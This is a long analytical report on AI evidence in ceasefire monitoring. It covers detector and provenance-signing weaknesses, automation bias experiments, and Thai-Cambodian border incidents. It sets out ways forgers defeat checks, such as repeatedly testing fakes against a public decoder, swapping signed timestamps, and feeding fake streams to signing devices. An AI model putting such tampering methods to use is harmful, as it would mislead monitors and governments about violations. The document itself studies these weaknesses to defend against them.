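If everyone has access to the decoder, a forger can keep altering a fake and checking it until the decoder no longer finds the mark. A company might therefore restrict its decoder to trusted users, so a monitoring mission would want to arrange access before a ceasefire begins.

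### Signed records of origin

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera that follows the standard computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's contents. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed a protected part of the file, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

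A valid signature is evidence of who signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected parts since, but it does not show that the scene was genuine or that the caption is true. If the separatists in Donetsk had filmed their roadside scene of charred bodies with a C2PA camera, the video could have carried a valid signature. Young and colleagues point out that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

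The signer can also lie about how the file was made. A record stating that a person made a picture can be cryptographically valid even if AI generated the picture, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). An honest signer may be deceived too. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an insecure device can't verify that the pixels came from the camera's sensor. If an attacker feeds a fake video stream into the device, the software signs it. Secure hardware inside the camera would make this harder, but even a secure camera can film a fake video playing on a screen.

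The present standard also has weaknesses in exactly the details that matter in a ceasefire dispute. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis whose authors include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, altered several signed files without breaking their signatures:

- **Time.** They replaced the trusted timestamp on an image, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. A forger could use this to move an old explosion into a truce.
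- **Place.** They changed the GPS location of a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone left that part of the file unprotected. A checking tool displayed the false location.

The tools can also give different results for the same signature. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid, another approved tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Some signatures can no longer be verified once their certificates expire. One image from an official pilot scheme in Arizona passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. A joint commission that reopened an old incident could mistake an expired certificate for tampering.

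Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Most of the problems they raise are in the design and the checking tools, so engineers could fix them, and Google and the coalition have adopted some of their suggestions. But no fix to the standard would stop someone from signing a recording of a staged attack.

### "Verified imagery" for ceasefire monitors

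Signing is more promising for a monitoring mission than for the internet as a whole because the mission chooses its own cameras, controls the keys and knows where it installed each device. Kemp proposes "verified imagery", which he describes as a type of digital watermark, to stop a party from inserting fakes into the monitoring data. He would add chain-of-custody safeguards, which usually means recording everyone who handles a file, and possibly a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to rewrite.

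Each camera could sign its footage as it records, number the files in order and send a hash of each file to a log that both parties hold. If someone later added a howitzer to a picture, the picture's hash would no longer match the one in the log, and if someone deleted a recording of an explosion, there would be a gap in the numbers. But the log would also preserve any false recording that a camera signed, so the mission would still have to protect the cameras.

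Kemp's claim that verified imagery can overcome the risk of tampering seems too optimistic. Young and colleagues think that results from a conventional offline camera can't be trusted with high confidence unless the camera has secure hardware, and cameras near a front line may well lose their connection. They also expect that a state could defeat even the best versions of signing and watermarking, and in Ukraine the parties most likely to tamper with the data are states with experienced hackers. Signing is still worthwhile because it would make tampering more difficult and easier to detect, but monitors should also keep other evidence.

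### The Minab school strike

A government can also make a serious mistake by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

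The accusation was more believable because a fake picture of the burial had also been widely shared. Full Fact found that it did not match images of the graves from Iranian state media. A forensic expert concluded that the picture was made with AI, and the account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find acknowledged this. Someone who had just seen that picture debunked could easily have assumed that the minister's photograph was fake too.

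Grok made the confusion worse by linking genuine footage of the Minab strike to a 2014 terrorist attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW found that video from Peshawar looks entirely different.

Although the burial picture was fake, the school in Minab may still have been damaged. Satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around it. The photograph of the graves was authentic, but an official would have needed other evidence to determine who had fired. In the first days, Iran accused both Israel and the United States, and Israel reportedly denied responsibility.

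Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. They argue that AI now gives every party an excuse to do the same, and that the burden of proof falls on the victims. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for food when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated. They cited the garbled English text on his blanket, but such text is common on mass-produced textiles. He spent hours trying to convince people that he was real.

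### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term *liar's dividend* for what a liar gains by dismissing true evidence as false. These denials become more believable as people come to think that fakes are common, so the liar benefits from other people's forgeries.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. In the first illustrative batch above, the detector passes 931 genuine clips and two fakes, so a party that calls a passed clip fake has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being right. In the second, it passes 665 genuine clips and 30 fakes, which raises the chance to about 4 per cent.

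Signing some recordings increases the doubt about the rest. If 560 of the 700 genuine clips in the second batch have signatures that a forger can't copy, 140 genuine clips and 300 fakes remain unsigned. The detector passes 133 of those genuine clips and 30 of the fakes, so an unsigned clip that passes has about an 18 per cent chance of being fake. That is more than four times as high as before, although the number of fakes hasn't changed.

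*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the extra doubt about unsigned footage as a penalty for not signing. That may be a useful incentive for a politician's press office, but it is unfair to a villager whose phone can't sign videos. In a ceasefire dispute, the army accused of shelling the village may hold signed footage from its own cameras, while the only recording of the shells landing may be unsigned.

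A denial does not always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that footage involving him and a colleague was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which contrasts this footage with actual deepfakes, found that people generally distrusted his post. Many cited his bad reputation, and others called on him to stand by his words. The public was less trusting and more uncertain than it was about an actual deepfake that the study examined. So a party with a record of lying may gain less from a denial, though it can still benefit if people are left unsure.

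### How a violator could escape blame

A party accused of a violation can more easily get a denial accepted by a joint commission than by the public, because it often has a vote on the commission. Suppose an army shells a village at night during a ceasefire. A resident films the explosions on a phone and sends the clip to relatives, and within an hour it is on Telegram and X. The army announces that the video is AI-generated.

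The army does not have to prove that the video is fake. If the commission decides by consensus, the army's delegates can refuse to endorse any finding while the video's authenticity is in doubt. They can run the clip through several public detectors and publish only the result that suits them. Night-time grain and shifting focus make a detector more likely to flag real footage as fake, and repeated compression may have erased details that a better detector could have used. The delegates can then demand the original file, knowing that the resident may have lost the phone or may be afraid to come forward.

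The army could also create false reasons to doubt the genuine clip. It might add an AI watermark to a copy and invite journalists to test that copy. Or it might anonymously post a crude AI video of the same attack and then expose it as fake, hoping people would dismiss the real video too.

An official can't ignore such denials, since some will be true. The parties could limit the abuse by agreeing in advance which detectors the commission will use, at what settings, and who will run them. They could also agree that neither a detector's flag nor a missing signature is enough by itself to reject a complaint. A party that called a video fake would then still have to address the rest of the evidence, including the craters in the village.

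## When officials trust or reject an AI assessment

An AI assessment affects a ceasefire only when someone acts on it or decides to ignore it. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion* means rejecting one even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Either can lead a government to respond wrongly to an alleged violation.

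*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when software labels a farmer's pipe as a mortar and an officer orders return fire. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a duty officer might ignore a camera feed because the map shows no detections, and miss a column of trucks massing behind the line.

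In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents involving friendly aircraft that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

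People tend to stop checking a system if their checks never find anything. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when their system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose a system gets 100 out of 1,000 assessments wrong. Its reviewers are used to finding mistakes and catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A more accurate system gets only ten wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just one, so nine get through. The more accurate system is still the better choice because it lets through fewer errors. But each of its errors has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the reviewers, compared with 20 per cent for the first system.

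This is especially dangerous with fabricated material, because a forger can choose a day when a false alarm would do the most damage.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to check the AI's assessments. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns of deskilling as people delegate more tasks to machines. An analyst who hasn't examined a crater unaided for a year may not notice when the software gives the wrong origin for a shell.

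Operators' confidence in AI can grow quickly. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that scepticism was common among operators at the start of DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in which AI proposed courses of action, but that they became more confident. That is good if the software is reliable. But a trial can justify confidence only in the conditions it tests, so operators also need to see how the software handles forged data.

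A conspicuous failure can make officials trust AI too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. If a government has to retract an accusation because the video behind it was fake, its officials may dismiss the next AI assessment even if it is correct.

Some distrust is justified, however. If only 2 per cent of rifle alerts in a buffer zone are correct, a guard there is right to doubt each one. That doubt isn't algorithm aversion, although it may still lead the guard to ignore a real rifle.

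### The experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults to test how people use such advice, with about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

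Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, the participant usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change the answer. The researchers presented this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

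Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

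The peak was close to the average level of AI background, which is worrying if most officials are also near the average. A minister who uses a chatbot to draft speeches may know enough to be impressed by AI without knowing how it fails. But the differences are modest, and the researchers could not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, so something else about the better-informed ones may explain part of the pattern.

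Changing an answer is the right choice when the adviser is correct and the participant was wrong, so a low switching rate can reflect stubbornness as well as good judgement. There is some evidence that knowledge of AI helped people switch at the right times. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of switching on AI advice rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

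A more serious problem is that most participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, but a trained analyst has much more, so the results are a poor guide to how often analysts would defer to an adviser.

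Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the general public in their experiment partly by arguing that relatively junior military personnel, rather than White House officials, would identify aircraft. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the results provide little evidence about the officials who decide whether to retaliate.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

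| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Answers changed after any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of the easier AI rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct AI advice counted as rejected, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

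(The study's descriptive tables give higher switching rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining the difference.)

The clearest result is that the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. This held after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the estimated rates are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

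The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The matched public changed their answers about equally often whatever the researchers said about testing.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning their trust better matched how reliable the adviser was. The cadets' attitudes were consistent with this. More of them found AI exciting, but they were also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

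But the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so an adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong about as often as one described as still in testing. The cadets reacted sensibly to the information they had, but an assurance unrelated to accuracy still nearly doubled how often they switched. A software company that exaggerates its testing, or an ally that vouches for a report it hasn't checked, could have the same effect on a government.

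#### The figures on algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and that algorithm aversion was therefore much more common than automation bias, but the published counts cast doubt on this.

Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of these rounds. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to rounds where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But there were only two possible answers and about half the advice was wrong, so the advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about 260 rounds.

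In the other rounds, the algorithm therefore seems to have given the same answer as the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be far below 45 per cent.

The finding on automation bias is more reliable, because people count as having followed wrong advice only if they changed their answer. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent also come only from rounds in which the advice was wrong.

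#### What explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it, because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task and took the survey three years later, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

The researchers argue that the delay matters little because the average person still knows little about AI. This is debatable, since many people were using chatbots by 2025 and may have learned from their mistakes. The case for AI education in particular is also weak, because AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

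#### Cadets and senior officials

Even a perfect comparison between cadets and civilians would not show how a defence minister behaves in a crisis. Each cadet could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide, and so could check the advice in the easier rounds. A minister who hears that the enemy has moved artillery into a withdrawal zone usually can't check the claim personally, and has no guide for judging whether a government ordered the move.

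The cadets also worked alone, had only seconds to answer and faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas ministers generally have hours, advisers and a great deal to lose. The study did not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A system that fails to flag troops massing behind the line may be at least as dangerous as one that raises a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid-career and senior officers, who may be more or less prone to these errors than cadets.

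### The NATO experiment

Neither survey used fabricated evidence, but an experiment in late 2025 did. Experienced NATO planners in the experiment ordered military action because of a fake news video, according to Rauschenbach in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Rauschenbach heads the public sector business of Reality Defender, the detection company that made the fake material.

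The planners worked under time pressure in a fictional scenario. They had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but Rauschenbach writes that they repeatedly ignored these reports in favour of the video.

NATO has published much less about it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence" at an event in Portugal that September. Three companies from France, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, with eight supporting experts, to examine how AI influences the decisions of operators and commanders. This may be the same experiment or an earlier stage of it, but NATO's account gives no results and doesn't mention deepfakes or Reality Defender.

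The command's later publications do not supply the missing information. *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), about the programme's closing event in Istanbul, does not mention the experiment. *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) summarises some of the programme's results and lists cognitive warfare as a topic for 2026, but it does not mention the experiment either.

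Neither NATO nor the company seems to have published figures on how many planners took part, believed the video or wanted to attack. Neither mentions a comparison group that saw only the accurate reports. Such a group would matter because people in a military exercise may expect an attack and order a response to ambiguous evidence. Rauschenbach asserts that the outcome "was not a failure of training", but her account does not compare planners with different training.

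The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that armed forces need automated deepfake detection at every level of command. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no independent evidence, so counting it as a second source would be circular reporting.

It is still quite plausible that a vivid video can outweigh a dry written report. If the account is true, the planners disregarded accurate information, some of it from what Rauschenbach calls "trusted analytical tools", because they found a video more convincing, not because they trusted analytical software too much. An official can therefore reject a correct AI assessment without being opposed to AI.

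### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a correct output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

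It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system because it was a machine. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew feared an attack from the air. They may have misread correct data because it did not match what they expected, and they might have misheard a human lookout for the same reason.

The distinction matters for training. Experience with a reliable system might have helped if the crew distrusted computers, but if they already believed an attack was coming, they needed someone to question that belief. An official who is sure the other side will break a ceasefire could likewise dismiss an AI assessment that correctly describes an explosion as an accident.

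Requiring crews to always follow the system would not be safe either. It might have saved Flight 655, but in the Patriot accidents the system was wrong.

### From the analyst to the minister

In the experiments, the person who made the decision received the advice directly, but in government an AI assessment usually passes through several people first. Suppose software finds a howitzer in a Telegram clip and locates it inside a withdrawal zone. The analyst can replay the clip and see that only one anonymous account posted it. She reports a "possible howitzer, single unverified source". A duty officer shortens this to "howitzer reported in the zone", and the minister is told that the enemy has moved artillery forward.

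By the time an assessment reaches the minister, he may not know that software was involved. If he doesn't know, he may accept the software's mistake because he trusts his staff, not because of automation bias. Teaching ministers about AI would therefore do little good unless staff also identify in briefings which findings came from AI.

A minister also has more political reason than an analyst to prefer one answer. One who has promised to punish the next violation may look weak if he doubts an assessment that a violation occurred, while one who negotiated the truce may have to admit that his policy has failed if he accepts it. Either minister can use AI as an excuse, the first by claiming that an advanced system confirmed the attack and the second by pointing out that AI makes mistakes.

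Fear of blame could push a minister to act or to wait. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This might encourage him to wait. But if soldiers have died, voters may blame him more for doing nothing than for hitting the wrong target.

In some ways a minister is better placed than the analyst. He can consult several services, and he often has longer to decide than a soldier who thinks he is under fire. He may also see a political reason to doubt the assessment that the analyst missed, for example that the other side had just won a concession it would lose by attacking. These advantages help only if he uses them before he takes a public position.

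An organisation's rules sometimes matter more than anyone's individual judgement. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standing procedures requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault.

Kahn and colleagues give the disputed example of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, training operators to be more sceptical would have changed little unless commanders also required more confidence.

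### International commitments

Governments have made some commitments to address automation bias, but none deals specifically with ceasefires. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the non-binding, US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under the declaration's Provision G, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

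The provision clearly covers an analyst who operates the software and a commander who authorises its use, but less clearly a foreign minister who reads a summary of the results. It also does not mention algorithm aversion, although training people in what a system does well could help with that too. An endorsement does not show that a government has trained anyone, and the figure of nearly 60 countries is now two years old.

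Governments have also discussed automation bias in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote a provisional text from May 2025 that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text is not binding, and its wording may have changed since. The convention's members are due to consider the results of the talks at a review conference in November 2026.

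Even if they adopt the wording, it may not cover most of the systems relevant here. The talks concern weapons, while software used to report ceasefire violations to a government does not fire weapons. Khlaaf's argument that decision-support systems can function much like autonomous weapons would support a broader rule, but a government could easily reject that interpretation.

The quoted provisions also don't specify what the training and other measures should include. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so attaching a long technical annex to a minister's briefing could have that effect.

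## How a wrong assessment becomes a military or diplomatic response

When a government accepts a wrong assessment, the damage depends on what it does next and whether it can undo that later. Sending only a letter does little harm. The examples in this table come from the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which fought each other in July and December 2025.

| Response | Example | How reversible it is |
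|---|---|---|
| Protest | Thailand complained about explosive devices near the border in June 2026, and Cambodia denied placing them | Easy to withdraw, especially if it was private |
| Public accusation | A Thai command announced a violation on Facebook in January 2026 | A correction is possible but embarrassing, and the public may already expect retaliation |
| Suspension of the agreement | Thailand paused a joint declaration in November 2025 | The government can resume it, but the other side may have stopped complying |
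| Military alert | An army moves guns forward or prepares its aircraft (hypothetical) | The army can stand down, but the other side may have gone on alert too |
| Warning shot or limited strike | Thai soldiers fired a warning shot in February 2026 | The firing can stop, but any deaths are permanent and may bring retaliation |
| Full resumption of fighting | Thailand began air strikes in December 2025 | Both sides have to agree to a new ceasefire |

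Even the mildest response can lead to a useful answer. Thairath reported that Cambodia replied in writing in June that it could not establish who owned the devices or when they had been placed. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand Calls on Cambodia to Strictly Respect and Adhere to the Joint* (2026) states that the warning shot in February followed a 40-mm grenade fired from the Cambodian side during a routine patrol.

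A government can easily post a public accusation, but undoing it is probably harder than it looks. A minister who has told voters that the enemy broke the truce will find it awkward to do nothing afterwards. The ceasefire agreement can give an angry government a formal way to respond without abandoning the whole ceasefire. Charap and colleagues suggest specifying conditions, such as repeated violations, that automatically lead the parties to renegotiate part of the agreement.

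### Why officials cut checking short

Fear of being attacked first is the most understandable reason to respond quickly. If an explosion is the start of an offensive, an army that waits for a laboratory report may lose its guns before it can use them. Bosack observes that rival armies see more risk in complacency than in wrongly assuming bad intent. That judgment may be sensible for soldiers under fire, but a single explosion four months into a truce is weak evidence of an offensive.

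Public footage adds to the pressure on the minister to respond because other people have now seen the evidence too. Once a clip is on television, journalists move from asking whether the attack happened to asking why the government has not responded. Casualties also add pressure. Tita Sanglee, an analyst of Southeast Asian politics, told DW that every new Thai injury from a mine put pressure on the army to respond.

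Officials also worry that an unpunished violation may invite another. But punishment deters violations only if it falls on the side that broke the agreement, because a government that is bombed for something it did not do learns that complying won't protect it.

Finally, if officials already believe that the other side cheats, they learn almost nothing from its denial, because they expect a guilty government and an innocent one to deny the attack equally often. To answer the accusation, the accused government has to offer something the accuser can check.

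### The mine blast of November 2025

Fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025 killed at least 43 people and displaced more than 300,000. On 26 October the two countries' prime ministers signed a joint declaration in Kuala Lumpur, witnessed by President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. On 10 November a landmine injured Thai soldiers near the border, and Thailand announced the same day that it was suspending the agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *Thailand calls off Cambodia deal after troops injured by landmine* (2025).

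Thailand's National Security Council formalised the suspension the next morning. Thailand also kept holding 18 Cambodian soldiers it had been due to release on 12 November. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the army chief justified the suspension as a way to protect Thailand's right to self-defence.

Thailand's first evidence was physical. Investigators found fragments of a PMN-2, an anti-personnel mine, in the crater and three more PMN-2s around it, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summary of Press Briefing on the Thailand* (2025). The army added that Cambodian troops had previously occupied the area, and concluded that Cambodia had newly planted the mines. Cambodia denied this on the evening of the blast. Its foreign ministry pointed to minefields left from the civil wars of the 1970s and 1980s, according to Nika (2025) in *Cambodia’s Deeply Concerned by Thailand’s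 Reported Suspension of Joint Declaration Implementation*.

Two weeks later, the Royal Thai Armed Forces Headquarters (2025) published its account of an inspection by observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). According to the account, the observers judged that the mines were new because of the disturbed soil and the pattern of the mines. They also checked the coordinates and concluded that every mine was in Thai territory, although the two countries dispute parts of the border.

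The mines could be "new" and still have been laid before Cambodia signed the declaration. The Thai military's account dates them to "the latest round of clashes", which most naturally means July. If so, they were far too recent to be left over from the civil war, but may already have been in the ground when the prime ministers met. The inspection is therefore stronger evidence against Cambodia's civil-war explanation than for Thailand's accusation that Cambodia violated the declaration by planting the mines.

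Thailand also had images from a phone. Its delegate said in *Right of Reply 1*, a statement to a meeting on the international mine ban, that Thai officers had found the phone at a former Cambodian position on 19 August. It held a video from June of soldiers learning to lay PMN-2 mines. The officers also used the owner's Telegram account to obtain pictures, dated 19 August, of soldiers placing one. If the date and identifications are right, this is fairly strong evidence that Cambodian soldiers laid a mine after the July ceasefire, but it does not show who laid the one that exploded in November.

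Cambodia's mine authority (CMAA, 2025) dismissed the claims about a soldier's phone as unverified and asked for a joint investigation with neutral international experts. There is no public sign that anyone fabricated the images, but because one party held the phone, an outside examiner would have good reason to ask for the original device.

For *Landmines that sparked the Thai-Cambodia clash were likely newly laid, experts say* (2025), Reuters gave four independent experts pictures that Thailand had supplied of mines from July. All four thought the mines were freshly laid, but they could not tell who had laid them. The files' metadata matched the dates of Thai demining operations but did not include a location.

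Thailand may well have been right that Cambodia laid the mines. But it suspended the agreement on the day of the blast and published the observers' findings two weeks later. That order is worrying because a government that follows it would respond just as quickly to a forged video or a mine planted as false evidence.

Trump intervened in mid-November to preserve the ceasefire, but it did not last. Euronews' *Tailândia lança novos ataques ao longo da fronteira com o Camboja* (2025) describes an exchange of fire on 7 December that lasted about 20 minutes by the Thai army's account. Each side accused the other of shooting first. Thailand launched air strikes the next day, and by the third week the fighting had killed at least 80 people and displaced more than 900,000, according to DW. The suspension left the countries with a weaker agreement when the shooting started, but it did not make the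 fighting inevitable, because four weeks passed between the two.

Domestic politics probably made the clashes harder to stop. Bloomberg's *Thai Leader's Hard Line on Cambodia Clash Risks Irking Trump* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul was using them to appeal to nationalist voters before an election. Fortune (2025) reported that on 12 December Trump called the explosion that had wounded Thai soldiers an accident. Thailand's foreign minister rejected this and cited the ASEAN observers' findings. A mediator who contradicts one side without publishing evidence may lose influence over that side.

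### The explosion of January 2026

A new truce began at noon on 27 December. The two governments agreed to use border coordination units to deal with incidents quickly and "prevent miscalculation", according to AKP's *Cambodia, Thailand Outlines Mechanisms for Effective Ceasefire Implementation* (2025).

On the morning of 6 January, shrapnel injured a Thai soldier at Hill 469. The Thai regional command posted on Facebook, "Urgent!!! Cambodia has violated the ceasefire." Kaohoon International's *Thai Soldier Injured near Border in Explosion from Cambodian Mortar* (2026) reported that the post accused Cambodian forces of firing mortar rounds, although the authorities were still investigating the cause. The Thai government's *Royal Thai Army Warns Cambodia to Uphold Ceasefire* (2026) reported that the unit's first report, at 7.40 a.m., had mentioned only an "unidentified weapon". The army then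 announced that further investigation had confirmed a mortar round.

The Cambodian side told the Thai unit that its personnel had made an "operational error", and later sent a more detailed letter. Soldiers clearing up their base had been burning rubbish at 7.27 a.m. when a leftover munition in the pile exploded, injuring two of them, according to The Nation's *Cambodia tells Thailand blast near Chong Bok was an accident* (2026). Bosack calls the incident a negligent discharge, but in this account nobody fired a weapon.

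A stray mortar round and a rubbish fire would both be accidents, but only the mortar round would mean that someone had fired a weapon. Thailand does not seem to have publicly settled which explanation was right. On 8 January, the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summary of the Weekly Press Briefing* (2026) still described the rubbish fire as something Cambodia was "claiming".

Thailand nevertheless did not fire back. It protested, demanded an apology and warned that it might retaliate if this happened again. Cambodia expressed regret and promised to investigate. Thailand later credited the prompt contact with calming the situation, according to the Thai Public Relations Department's *Summary of the Weekly Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation* (2026).

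This is encouraging, because the two governments contained the incident without agreeing on what had exploded. But the hotline may not be the only reason they managed it. The injury was minor, and both countries had just come out of three weeks of war. Cambodia also gave a specific explanation, which included casualties of its own, rather than a flat denial. *Observadores de Asean verifican frontera tailandesa-camboyana* (Hernández Solano, 2026) reports that the truce was still under inspection ten months later, when ASEAN observers visited the border again.

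Neither government mentioned an AI assessment in its account of either incident. These cases show how governments act on disputed evidence but provide no direct evidence of how AI would change that.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

The Gulf of Tonkin reports of August 1964 show how doubts about intelligence can disappear before it reaches a president. The case involved neither a ceasefire nor AI, but the intelligence passed through several organisations, much as an AI assessment would today.

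On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox. On the night of 4 August, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, but this one had not happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describes the error in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. The agency declassified his account in 2005.

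The error began when American analysts intercepted North Vietnamese messages about salvaging boats damaged on 2 August and misread them as preparations for an attack. Their warning reached the destroyers, so the crews were expecting an attack when unclear radar and sonar contacts appeared in the dark.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, soon reported that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts, and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". He later became more confident that there had been an initial ambush, but still described a confusing picture. Officials in Washington then relied heavily on intercepted messages to decide whether an attack had taken place.

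One of those messages seemed to be a North Vietnamese report of the battle. In one version, the speaker's side had "sacrificed two comrades". The NSA's translation changed this to two ships, which matched the destroyer crews' claims to have sunk enemy boats. Hanyok concluded that the message was probably about the real battle of 2 August.

He also found that the reports sent to senior officials left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts. The omitted intercepts would have shown that no attack had taken place. Before the real attack, the Americans had intercepted North Vietnamese messages tracking the Maddox and directing the boats. On 4 August they intercepted no such messages, but an official who saw only the selected intercepts could not have noticed this.

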